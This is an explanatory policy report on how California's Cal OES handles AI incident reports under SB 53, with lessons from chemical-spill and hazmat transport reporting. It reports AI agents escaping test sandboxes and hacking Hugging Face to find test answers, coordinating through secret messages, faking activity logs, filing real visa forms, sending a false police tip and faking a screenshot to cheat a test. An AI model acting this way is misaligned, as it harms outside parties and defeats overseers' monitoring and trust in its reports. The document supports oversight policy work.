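# Designing AI incident reporting for emergency management agencies

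## How AI incidents came to be reported to an emergency agency

An AI incident report is a notice that something has gone wrong with an artificial intelligence system, sent to a body outside the company that built it. The incident may be a death, a theft, or a case in which a program given one task did another, unasked, on somebody else's computer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition that covers both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. As of July 2025, the field had not agreed on a standard definition.

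Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents", a narrow class of grave events, to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES deals mostly with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI system breaks out of its test environment. New York and Illinois have passed laws that define critical safety incidents in essentially the same way as California's, but they do not take effect until the start of 2027.

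### What an emergency management agency does

Emergency management agencies warn the public and other agencies that a hazard is coming or has struck. They coordinate fire departments, police, hospitals, utilities and the National Guard, none of which has authority over the others, but rarely put out fires themselves. They also organise mutual aid, the standing arrangement by which a county that has run out of fire engines borrows them from its neighbours. Afterwards they manage recovery, including damage surveys, applications for federal money and rebuilding. The mission statement in Cal OES's *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025) extends this work to "all hazards and threats", and the agency's seven strategic goals include cybersecurity.

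The routines behind this work depend on an event having a place, a time and visible damage. In its account of 2025, Cal OES reports that in January it moved firefighting crews and equipment into Southern California ahead of forecast fire weather, and that fires then broke out across Los Angeles, Ventura and San Bernardino. The agency knew from the forecast where to send engines and roughly when. After a fire like that, inspectors can count the burned houses.

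AI incidents often give emergency managers no area to evacuate and no damage to survey. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case that the developer Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's public website and submitted that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. An emergency manager who had learned of this in May would have had neither an area to evacuate nor damage to survey. Mutual aid would have helped little, since a neighbouring county is unlikely to have spare staff who can read a model's activity logs.

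Some AI incidents would look much more familiar to emergency agencies. If a model helped someone release a pathogen or shut down part of the power grid, the result would be an outbreak or a blackout, and these agencies plan for both. The case for involving them is strongest once a software failure causes casualties, and weaker before then, when the only evidence may be on a developer's servers.

### How the task reached Cal OES

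California first considered creating a specialist body. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes this history in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a September hearing. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have created a Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) to issue guidance, update the law's scope by regulation and set auditing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that any California rule had to be based on empirical evidence.

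Newsom then commissioned a group of academics and policy experts, whose findings appeared in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, because the combination would gather the most evidence. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows that advice and divides the work among existing bodies rather than creating a board. Cal OES receives the reports, the Attorney General enforces the law, and the Department of Technology advises the Legislature each year on whether the definitions of covered companies and models need updating.

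Public.Law's *Government Code section 11549.65* already required Cal OES to analyse, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. The Legislature added that section in 2024, according to the history note in Counsel Stack's *GOV Code § 11549.65* (2026). Emergency planners routinely study hazards such as earthquakes in advance, but receiving confidential reports from technology companies about the inner behaviour of their products is a different kind of work.

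The act follows an approach called "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law lets AI companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the relevant expertise. The companies must disclose the evidence behind those practices, including incident reports, for public bodies to check. The Carnegie group expects early design choices to shape California's handling of AI risk for years. One of these choices is how to triage incident reports, that is, sort them by urgency and by who should deal with them.

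### Who must report, and what

The duties depend on how much computation was used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. It counts as a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A machine performing a billion billion steps per second would take a little over three years to do that many. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model.

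A "frontier developer" is a person (including a company) that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power for it. The act therefore covers a company once it starts a large enough training run, possibly months before it has a product. A "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenues, combined with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

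The other central term is "catastrophic risk". The risk must be both foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that the developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

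- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

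Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. Members of the public may report them through the same mechanism, but Cal OES is only required to review the reports from developers. Either the agency or the Attorney General may pass incident reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Cal OES may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated rules then meets California's reporting requirements by following them.

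Through a second mechanism, large frontier developers alone must send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, meaning use by their own staff or on their own systems. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and communicates in writing. Earlier drafts would have required companies to publish these assessments, but the final version keeps them confidential, and within Cal OES only staff with a specific need to know may see them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model, when no public document yet describes it. The act expressly requires Cal OES to review incident reports, but not these summaries.

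Enforcement is fairly light. A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. The $1 million maximum is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue that qualified the developer as large. Frontier developers with less revenue must also report incidents, but the penalty does not apply to them.

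### The portal

Cal OES receives both kinds of document through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), which the Governor of California (2026) described in August as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. State law, as reproduced by FindLaw, also requires Cal-CSIC to run a Cyber Incident Response Team that leads the detection, reporting and handling of cyber threats across the state. AI reports therefore go to a unit that knows computer intrusions well, though an AI incident may not involve one, as with the model that filed the visa forms without having been hacked.

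Cal OES's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, has a link and a QR code for a secure portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially submit critical safety incidents and the periodic summaries. Much of the rest of the AI section repeats the Legislature's findings, and it refers readers to the bill for more information. Members of the public will probably have to read the statutory definitions above to work out whether an event qualifies. The page also offers free membership in a cybersecurity information-sharing network for local governments.

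Outsiders cannot easily judge how much AI expertise Cal OES has for running the portal. Michael Chen, a member of the Carnegie writing group, now works there, so the agency has hired at least one AI specialist. In the accountability report it filed nine days before the act took effect, Cal OES analysed only one risk, the loss of experienced staff. About 11% of its workforce was within five years of being eligible to retire.

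### What a report is for

A report can help people respond to an incident while it is still going on, help an enforcer establish whether a company broke the law, and help developers, regulators and researchers learn from the event so they can prevent the next one. These purposes require different information, as another case in Hoefer's account illustrates. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October.

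To respond immediately, the police needed to know only three things in July, which were which tip was false, whether the same system had sent others, and the telephone number of someone who could stop it. An enforcer would want dates and names, such as when Anthropic's staff first saw the tip and who decided when to call. Engineers at other companies would have little use for any of that. They would want to know how a model under test could reach a real police department, which safeguard should have stopped it, and how often something similar had nearly happened. Answering the engineers' questions well takes weeks of investigation, and a company's lawyers would be most reluctant to send that answer. As Hoefer points out, a candid account of which safeguards failed and what the engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a recurrence.

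In its findings, the California Legislature gave response as the main purpose of timely incident reports, which were to let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". The procedure it enacted is poorly suited to that purpose. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must quickly tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, and the act does not name Cal OES as that authority. The Assembly committee explained that law enforcement could act swiftly "in ways OES may not be" able to. The developer must report separately to Cal OES within 15 days. Because urgent warnings go to others and the Attorney General handles penalties, Cal OES is best placed under the present law to support learning from incidents. Its main means of doing so is an annual report of anonymised and aggregated findings, first due on 1 January 2027 according to the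 state's list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked outside websites and companies, Newsom asked GovOps and Cal OES to recommend how to widen the reportable incidents to include loss of control and how to require a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). GovOps consulted Cal OES and a panel of outside experts, and the state announced the resulting proposals, which include broader incident reporting and a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The proposals are not law, but if the Legislature adopted the shutdown power, the agency holding it would need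 facts within hours, and slow reports suited to learning from incidents would no longer be enough.

### Three older reporting systems

Other industries have reported accidents to government for decades, and three of their reporting systems are closely relevant to California's choices. Cal OES knows chemical-release reporting best, because its warning centre takes the calls for California. Federal laws of 1980 and 1986 require a facility that releases more than a set amount of a listed chemical to notify national, state and local authorities at once. The duty to report depends on the amount released, so the caller does not have to wait to find out whether anyone is hurt.

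California was the first state to require data-breach notification, under a law that took effect in 2003, and every other state has since followed. A company that loses control of people's personal information must tell those people. In many states, it must also tell the attorney general if the breach is large. The notice is mainly for the victims, who can then change a password or freeze their credit.

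The reporting law closest in subject matter is the federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It provides for companies in sectors such as energy, water and health care to report serious cyberattacks and ransom payments to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which must then use the reports to warn others. Congress left CISA to define by regulation which incidents count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes, in a comment on the phrase "critical safety incident", that this definition was still unsettled four years later.

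## What California's threshold covers and which incidents it missed

California's legislators defined a critical safety incident in SB 53 itself, whereas Congress left CISA to define a reportable cyber incident. SB 53 therefore gave developers a threshold from the first day. The first serious test of that threshold came in July 2026, when the public learned that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. State officials concluded that the breach fell below the threshold.

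### The four categories

The text of the act is in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a critical safety incident as an event that fits any of four categories, three of which require harm that has already happened.

| Category | What must happen | Harm that must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
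| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| Loss of control | A frontier model escapes control | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

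Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, but theft alone does not trigger a report. If spies copied a model's weights in March and someone used the copy to injure a person in December, the developer would have nothing to report until December. The act sets no minimum number of victims here, so one person's broken wrist would be enough.

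Property damage alone can satisfy the catastrophic-harm category, but under the definition of catastrophic risk, the harm must arise from a model helping with weapons, committing a crime without human supervision or evading control. A cyberattack in which a criminal directed a model step by step would probably not qualify, however large the losses, because a human supervised it throughout.

The act does not define loss of control. On an ordinary reading, the category would cover a model that moved a laboratory robot against its operators' instructions and broke a technician's arm, but not one that occupied another company's servers for a month without injuring anyone.

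The deception category is the only one that can cover a near miss, because it does not require a victim. It applies only when three conditions all hold: the model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, it did so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations is sensible, because developers build tests to elicit deception, and deception in such a test is an ordinary research finding. The exception applies only to this category, so a developer would still have to report an injury that a model caused during a test.

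### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the breach to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

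OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face stopped the attack without help, days before OpenAI linked it to the test. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

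In late August METR and Redwood Research, research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published a fuller account. The San Francisco news outlet Mission Local summarised their findings in September. Agents had left secret messages for one another on a message board inside OpenAI's systems. Around 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

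### Applying the definition

Neither the weights category nor the loss-of-control category applies, because both require a death or an injury and nobody reported one. This is true whether or not the agents touched any model's weights, and even though they had plainly escaped OpenAI's control.

The catastrophic-harm category also doesn't apply, but only because the damage was too small. The agents had carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, which are both listed routes to catastrophic harm. But the financial harm was limited, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the legal research group LawAI.

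The deception category is much harder to rule out. When Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions in July, they were unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone. The agents might have just used every available means of solving the task, and public accounts did not yet show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The August findings that agents faked their activity logs are strong evidence of deception, because developers rely on those logs to see what their agents have done.

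The exception for evaluations probably does not apply either. It covers an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, and OpenAI had designed this one to elicit hacking. Arnold and Llerena also thought the breach arguably fell outside the exception. KQED described the exception more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

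The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena expected to be the hardest to satisfy. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions, and that this breach was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. It is also reasonable to argue that the condition was met, because the act lists unsupervised cyberattacks as a route to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just carried out a smaller attack while evading their developer's monitoring. A careful lawyer could defend either answer, since the act neither sets a baseline for measuring an increase in risk nor defines how large a "material" increase is.

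Jonathan Snow, deputy director for the Homeland Security Division of Cal OES, told a hearing on privacy and consumer protection on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood Research had not yet published their findings. An agency spokesperson later told the outlet that the law is not meant to capture every cyber incident involving AI companies. That is a fair description of SB 53, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the deception category. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote more cautiously that no breakout so far had "clearly" met the threshold.

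Vague wording matters more here because the developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies, and it only has to explain that decision if it files a report. If it decides that an incident does not qualify, Cal OES would normally not learn that it had considered the question. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

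### Other incidents below the threshold

Mission Local reports that, besides the Hugging Face breach, SB 53 failed to cover the breakouts that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed and a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Fischer and Presta describe an OpenAI agent that breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and a test by an outside laboratory during which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. The 20 visa applications that Hoefer recounts involved no hacking. In November the Governor of California referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

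GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, lists the other ways people outside the companies learned of these events: independent research, disclosures by AI firms and by the companies their agents had breached, and the work of government evaluators. Data-breach laws did little to fill the gap because most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data, as Fischer and Presta note.

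California sought more information about the Hugging Face incident using powers separate from incident reporting. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its models' security and risks, Duball reported on 2 October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A subpoena can obtain far more information than a short incident report, but the Attorney General has to know that something happened before he can investigate it. In this case, he could rely on what the two companies had already made public.

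Because disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could also set the limits of the outside inquiry. It restricted METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated and repaired the failure.

In Europe, OpenAI did report the same breach to a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European AI Office. Its definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, so it arguably did not cover the Hugging Face breach any better than California's does. European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it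 is not binding. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI reported the breach anyway, and that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The guidance may have influenced OpenAI, though one case cannot establish that. The case does show that a regulator can use a report about an incident that injured nobody.

### The case for a narrow threshold

Cal OES must review every critical safety incident report that a developer submits, so broadening the definition would add to its work, and the volume could be large. Arnold and Llerena recall METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one instance, a model that was supposed to update a web application produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. This is deception in the everyday sense, but a report of it would be of no use to an emergency agency. If developers had to report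 every such episode, the agency's staff would spend much of their time reviewing failed tests and might take longer to reach a serious report.

A narrow threshold can also give companies legal certainty. An engineer may struggle to decide whether a model was "out of control", but whether somebody went to hospital is usually a question of fact. Large frontier developers face penalties for failing to report, so they have good reason to want a test they can apply without guessing. Three of SB 53's categories come reasonably close to providing such a test, at least for harm. The deception category, which was the only one that might have covered the summer's incidents, does not.

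The law's limits also reflect the objections that defeated its predecessor, SB 1047. In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind that bill were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction. After Newsom vetoed it, its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, needed a bill that the governor would sign. Opponents also worried about the cost to small companies. According to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, an amendment limited "large developers" to those with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid overburdening start-ups. The final law sets the threshold at $500 million. The September 2025 analysis for the Assembly notes further changes "to address opposition concerns", and KQED reports that legislators softened the bill to overcome industry resistance.

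Legislators did not necessarily expect early reports, either. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. On this view, the Legislature wrote the definition for more dangerous models than those of 2025, and few or no reports in the first year would not have meant the law was failing. The weakness of this view is that the definition stayed the same even though the models changed within months.

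*Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" that gives a broader argument for restraint. Governments that regulate too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. This is a good reason to be careful about rules on how companies build their models, but a much weaker reason to limit reporting, because reports supply the evidence that governments are waiting for. *Trust but Verify* also lists the reporting of sufficient information on serious incidents among the things California has yet to secure.

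Arnold and Llerena go further, arguing that the government will learn little new if developers report only mass casualties and enormous losses. Someone usually has to investigate an incident to decide whether it shows increased catastrophic risk, so the law requires developers to know already what a report is meant to help establish. They would widen the definition as long as reporting requires little of developers, and keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. This answers the complaint about burdens on developers, since a report with a date and a short description takes little work. It does less to address the concern about Cal OES, which must still find people able to understand the reports.

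### Proposals to widen the definition

Wiener's view shifted over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but unfinished. By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach because it had several ways to trigger a report. He was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in having been right. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI argued that the audits could have helped prevent such incidents, which is plausible but untestable. Two of the bill's congressional opponents, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

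Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's annual review under the act covers the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not the definition of a critical safety incident. Cal OES can recognise equivalent federal standards, but it cannot change the threshold. The Legislature would have to do that or delegate the task. Arnold and Llerena recommend delegating a narrow power to refine the reporting rules as regulators learn which events matter.

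OpenAI asked California to change SB 53 on 21 August. It had once opposed the law and was the first major AI developer to request a change, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

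This wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" suggests that a failed attempt might also count. It would remove the injury requirement, which was the main obstacle in July. But it follows the facts of that breach closely. It would still miss the visa applications, because the model bypassed no security controls, and it might miss the hijacking of a website that held nothing confidential. The emphasis on training and evaluation is also a smaller change than it seems, because SB 53 already applies to incidents inside a company and the reporting form must record whether an incident was associated with internal use of a model.

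Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* of 18 September went further. It gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on, among other things, a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large frontier developers had recently reported. Any definition that meets this instruction must therefore cover the Hugging Face breach. The order did not change the law, and the agency was to advise only on whether such amendments were feasible and likely to work. On the same day, GovAI published its brief, which recommended that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

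The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's summary makes one recommendation on incident reporting, to "expand safety incident reporting", and gives no new definition. It gives more space to related measures. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and require verified procedures for shutting down models. Mandatory testing could reveal some dangerous behaviour that a company had decided did not qualify as an incident.

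These are still only recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI companies, urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or to act under his existing powers. In September, Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session, Kuang reported. The bill's drafters will have to replace the injury requirement with another test of seriousness, so that Cal OES receives reports of the cyberattacks but not the fake screenshots.

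## How to set a threshold: lessons from chemical releases

One alternative to the injury requirement comes from the law on chemical spills, which Cal OES already helps administer. A plant that releases 200 pounds of acrylonitrile, a toxic liquid used to make plastics, must report the release even if nobody has breathed any in. The duty to report depends on the amount released, which staff can often estimate from a tank gauge.

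### The reportable quantity

Two federal acts govern reports of chemical releases. The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA, also called Superfund) deals with cleaning up hazardous substances. It requires the person in charge of a site or vessel to call the National Response Center, a federal line staffed around the clock. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 (EPCRA) also requires calls to state and local emergency planners when a release could affect people beyond the site.

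The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the reportable quantities. EPA's *CERCLA and EPCRA Release Reporting Requirements* (1998), a training manual for hotline staff, gives five conditions for a CERCLA report. There must be (1) a release (2) of a hazardous substance (3) from a vessel or facility (4) in an amount that equals or exceeds the reportable quantity (5) within 24 hours. The 24 hours are the period over which the facility adds up what escaped, not a deadline for reporting. The call is due as soon as someone discovers that the total has reached the reportable quantity.

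Every listed substance has a reportable quantity of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 pounds. The quantity is one pound for vinyl chloride and 5,000 pounds for acetone, according to Lion's *Superfund and Right-to-Know Act FAQ*. Congress initially set the quantity at one pound for every substance unless an earlier law had set another figure, and let EPA change it by regulation. The list now has about 800 substances, according to EPA's *Hazardous Substance Designations and Release Notifications*.

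Under EPA's *Reportable Quantity (RQ) Adjustment Methodology*, staff set the threshold by rating a substance on six properties: toxicity to aquatic life, acute toxicity to mammals, ignitability, reactivity, toxicity over long exposure, and potential to cause cancer. Each rating yields a tentative quantity, and EPA starts with the lowest. If the substance breaks down fairly quickly into something less hazardous, EPA raises the quantity by one level. If it breaks down into something more hazardous, EPA uses the quantity for that more hazardous substance. For example, a chemical with tentative quantities of 1,000 pounds for ignitability, 100 for aquatic toxicity and 10 for cancer would start at 10 pounds, and might move up to 100 if sunlight destroyed it quickly.

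These levels correspond to toxicity in animal tests. A table in a related Clean Water Act rule, reproduced by J. J. Keller (2024), matches the 100-pound level to substances that kill half the test animals at an oral dose of 1 to 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The 1,000-pound level corresponds to 10 to 100 milligrams per kilogram. Ten times as much of a chemical can therefore leak before anyone has to report it if the chemical is one-tenth as toxic. EPA chose the five levels partly for convenience. Its *Superfund Reportable Quantities (RQs)* explains that the agency took them from the Clean Water Act because they had worked there and companies already knew them.

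### A worked example

Suppose a plant stores a mixture that is 40% acrylonitrile, which has a reportable quantity of 100 pounds. At eight in the morning a pipe leaks 150 pounds of the mixture onto open ground. That is 60 pounds of acrylonitrile (150 × 0.4), so the plant does not have to make a federal report. At eight in the evening the same pipe leaks another 120 pounds, which contain 48 pounds of acrylonitrile. The plant has now lost 108 pounds of acrylonitrile in twelve hours and must report the release immediately.

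If the second leak had come two days later, neither would have been reportable under federal law. The second leak also would not have counted if it had stayed entirely inside a closed building, but it would have counted if it had seeped through cracks in a concrete floor or escaped as vapour through a vent. Amounts of different chemicals are not added together, so releasing half the limit of one and half the limit of another does not trigger a report.

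If the plant does not know what is in the mixture, it must instead compare the total weight of the spill with the lowest reportable quantity among the ingredients. If acrylonitrile has the lowest quantity, the morning leak counts as 150 pounds and the plant has to call twelve hours earlier. A company with poor records therefore has to report sooner than one that knows what it spilled.

None of these steps requires anyone to establish that the spill did harm. Reporting depends on a measurable loss of containment. EPA states that a reportable quantity does not show whether a particular release is hazardous and serves only as a trigger for a possible government response. Three of SB 53's four incident categories, by contrast, require harm to have occurred.

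### Transport: a call now or a report later

The rules for trucks, trains, ships and aircraft use injury too, but mainly to decide how urgent a report is. Section 171.15 of the federal transport rules, *Immediate notice of certain hazardous materials incidents* in the eCFR, requires a telephone call within 12 hours if a hazardous material kills someone or puts them in hospital. It also requires a call if the public has to leave an area for an hour or more, if a major road or transport facility closes for that long, or if an aircraft has to change its flight pattern. Any spill of radioactive or infectious material, with an exception for medical waste, must be reported by telephone, as must a fire or similar event caused by a battery during air transport. The person holding the material must also call about any other situation they think warrants it.

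The eCFR's *Detailed hazardous materials incident reports* (section 171.16) requires a written report within 30 days of discovery. Carriers must report any incident that requires a telephone call, almost any unintentional release, and structural damage to a large cargo tank "even if there is no release of hazardous material". The rule therefore covers some near misses, such as a tanker that overturns and dents its shell without leaking. A Federal Register notice shows that regulators deliberately added the requirement to report tank damage without a release in a 2003 revision, which also widened the exceptions for minor events. Carriers need not report small drips from the routine operation of a valve, or spills of less than 20 litres of many lower-danger liquids from small packages.

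This division is useful for AI because severe consequences prompt a quick call, while a much wider class of failures is still recorded. Concrete lists can still leave some doubts, and PHMSA, the federal agency that regulates these shipments, has published answers to frequently asked questions about both sections.

### California's "threatened release"

California also requires reports before anything has leaked. *CA Health & Safety Code Section 25510* (Public.Law) requires a business that handles hazardous materials to immediately report "any release or threatened release" to Cal OES and the local agency. The Los Angeles Fire Department's *Spill / Release Notification* defines a threatened release as a condition that creates a substantial probability of harm and makes immediate action reasonably necessary. Its examples are a storage tank that has begun to lean and a valve so corroded that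 it seems about to fail.

This duty is broader than the federal one and harder to apply. ESCI EnviroServices' *Spill & Release Reporting* (2025), a set of conference slides, describes the federal limits as mostly quantitative and California's as mostly based on hazard. The state regulation waives the report if there is a "reasonable belief" that the event poses no significant hazard, and it leaves "significant" undefined to give local agencies discretion. Los Angeles defined the word using criteria that a worker on site can observe. A release is significant there if it enters the soil, air or a storm drain, injures someone, requires a respirator to clean up, or is still not cleaned up after an hour.

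In 2021 Cal OES tried to settle the question statewide with a proposed regulation, *Hazardous Material Release Reporting, Inventory, And Response Plans*, which would have exempted "contained" and "incidental" releases and defined both terms. *CalOES Proposes Rules to Clarify California Release Reporting Requirements*, a commentary by the law firm Downey Brand, reports that stakeholders still found the definitions ambiguous. Cal OES therefore has experience with the problems unclear terms cause, and SB 53 leaves another term, "materially", undefined.

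The state's rules for underground tanks are clearer about alarms. Section 2650 of title 23 of the California Code of Regulations requires owners to report monitoring results that indicate a release may have occurred. An owner is exempt only if the monitoring device proves defective, the owner immediately repairs, recalibrates or replaces it, and further monitoring does not confirm the first result. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to report any unexplained alert from its monitoring system unless it had shown the alert was false.

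### AI has no pound

AI incidents have no unit of measurement comparable to the pound for chemical releases. A pound of vinyl chloride is as poisonous in Fresno as in Oakland, and toxicologists can test it on animals. An AI agent that enters one outside computer might read a public file or shut down a hospital's pharmacy. The 10<sup>26</sup> operations in SB 53 measure the size of a training run, which doesn't indicate how serious an incident is. Any threshold based on containment will need substitutes for the pound, and every plausible one has faults.

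The nearest equivalent to a chemical release is an agent acting outside its permitted environment. Developers usually know where that boundary lies because they configure it, but they could also move it. If a company gave its test agents access to the whole internet, an agent that attacked a website would still be inside its permitted environment. A better test is whether the owner of the outside system permitted the agent's action. This would still need an exception for trivial cases, such as an agent fetching a public web page that isn't on its approved list.

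Chemical regulators have also argued over what counts as a release into the environment. EPA once treated placing a hazardous substance in an open container as a release. A federal appeals court overturned that reading, holding that exposure to the open air was only the threat of a release unless the substance evaporated or otherwise got out. The 1998 manual for hotline staff described the meaning of "into the environment" as still controversial and dependent on the case.

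A strong advantage of counting the third-party systems an agent touched is that their owners keep their own logs. Hugging Face, for example, found the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI traced it. But the raw number is a poor measure of severity, because an agent doing ordinary research may visit thousands of websites, and a single water utility matters more than 500 blogs. A company could also shrink the count by treating a cloud provider with 500 customers as one system. Only entry without the owner's permission should count, and one such entry should be enough to meet the threshold.

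Security engineers already distinguish between an ordinary account and administrator rights, so the privileges an agent gains could form a scale similar to EPA's five levels. A developer could defeat this scale by giving agents administrator rights at the start of every test, leaving them no further privileges to gain. The scale would also miss harm that needs no special access, such as an agent sending a false tip to the police through a public form.

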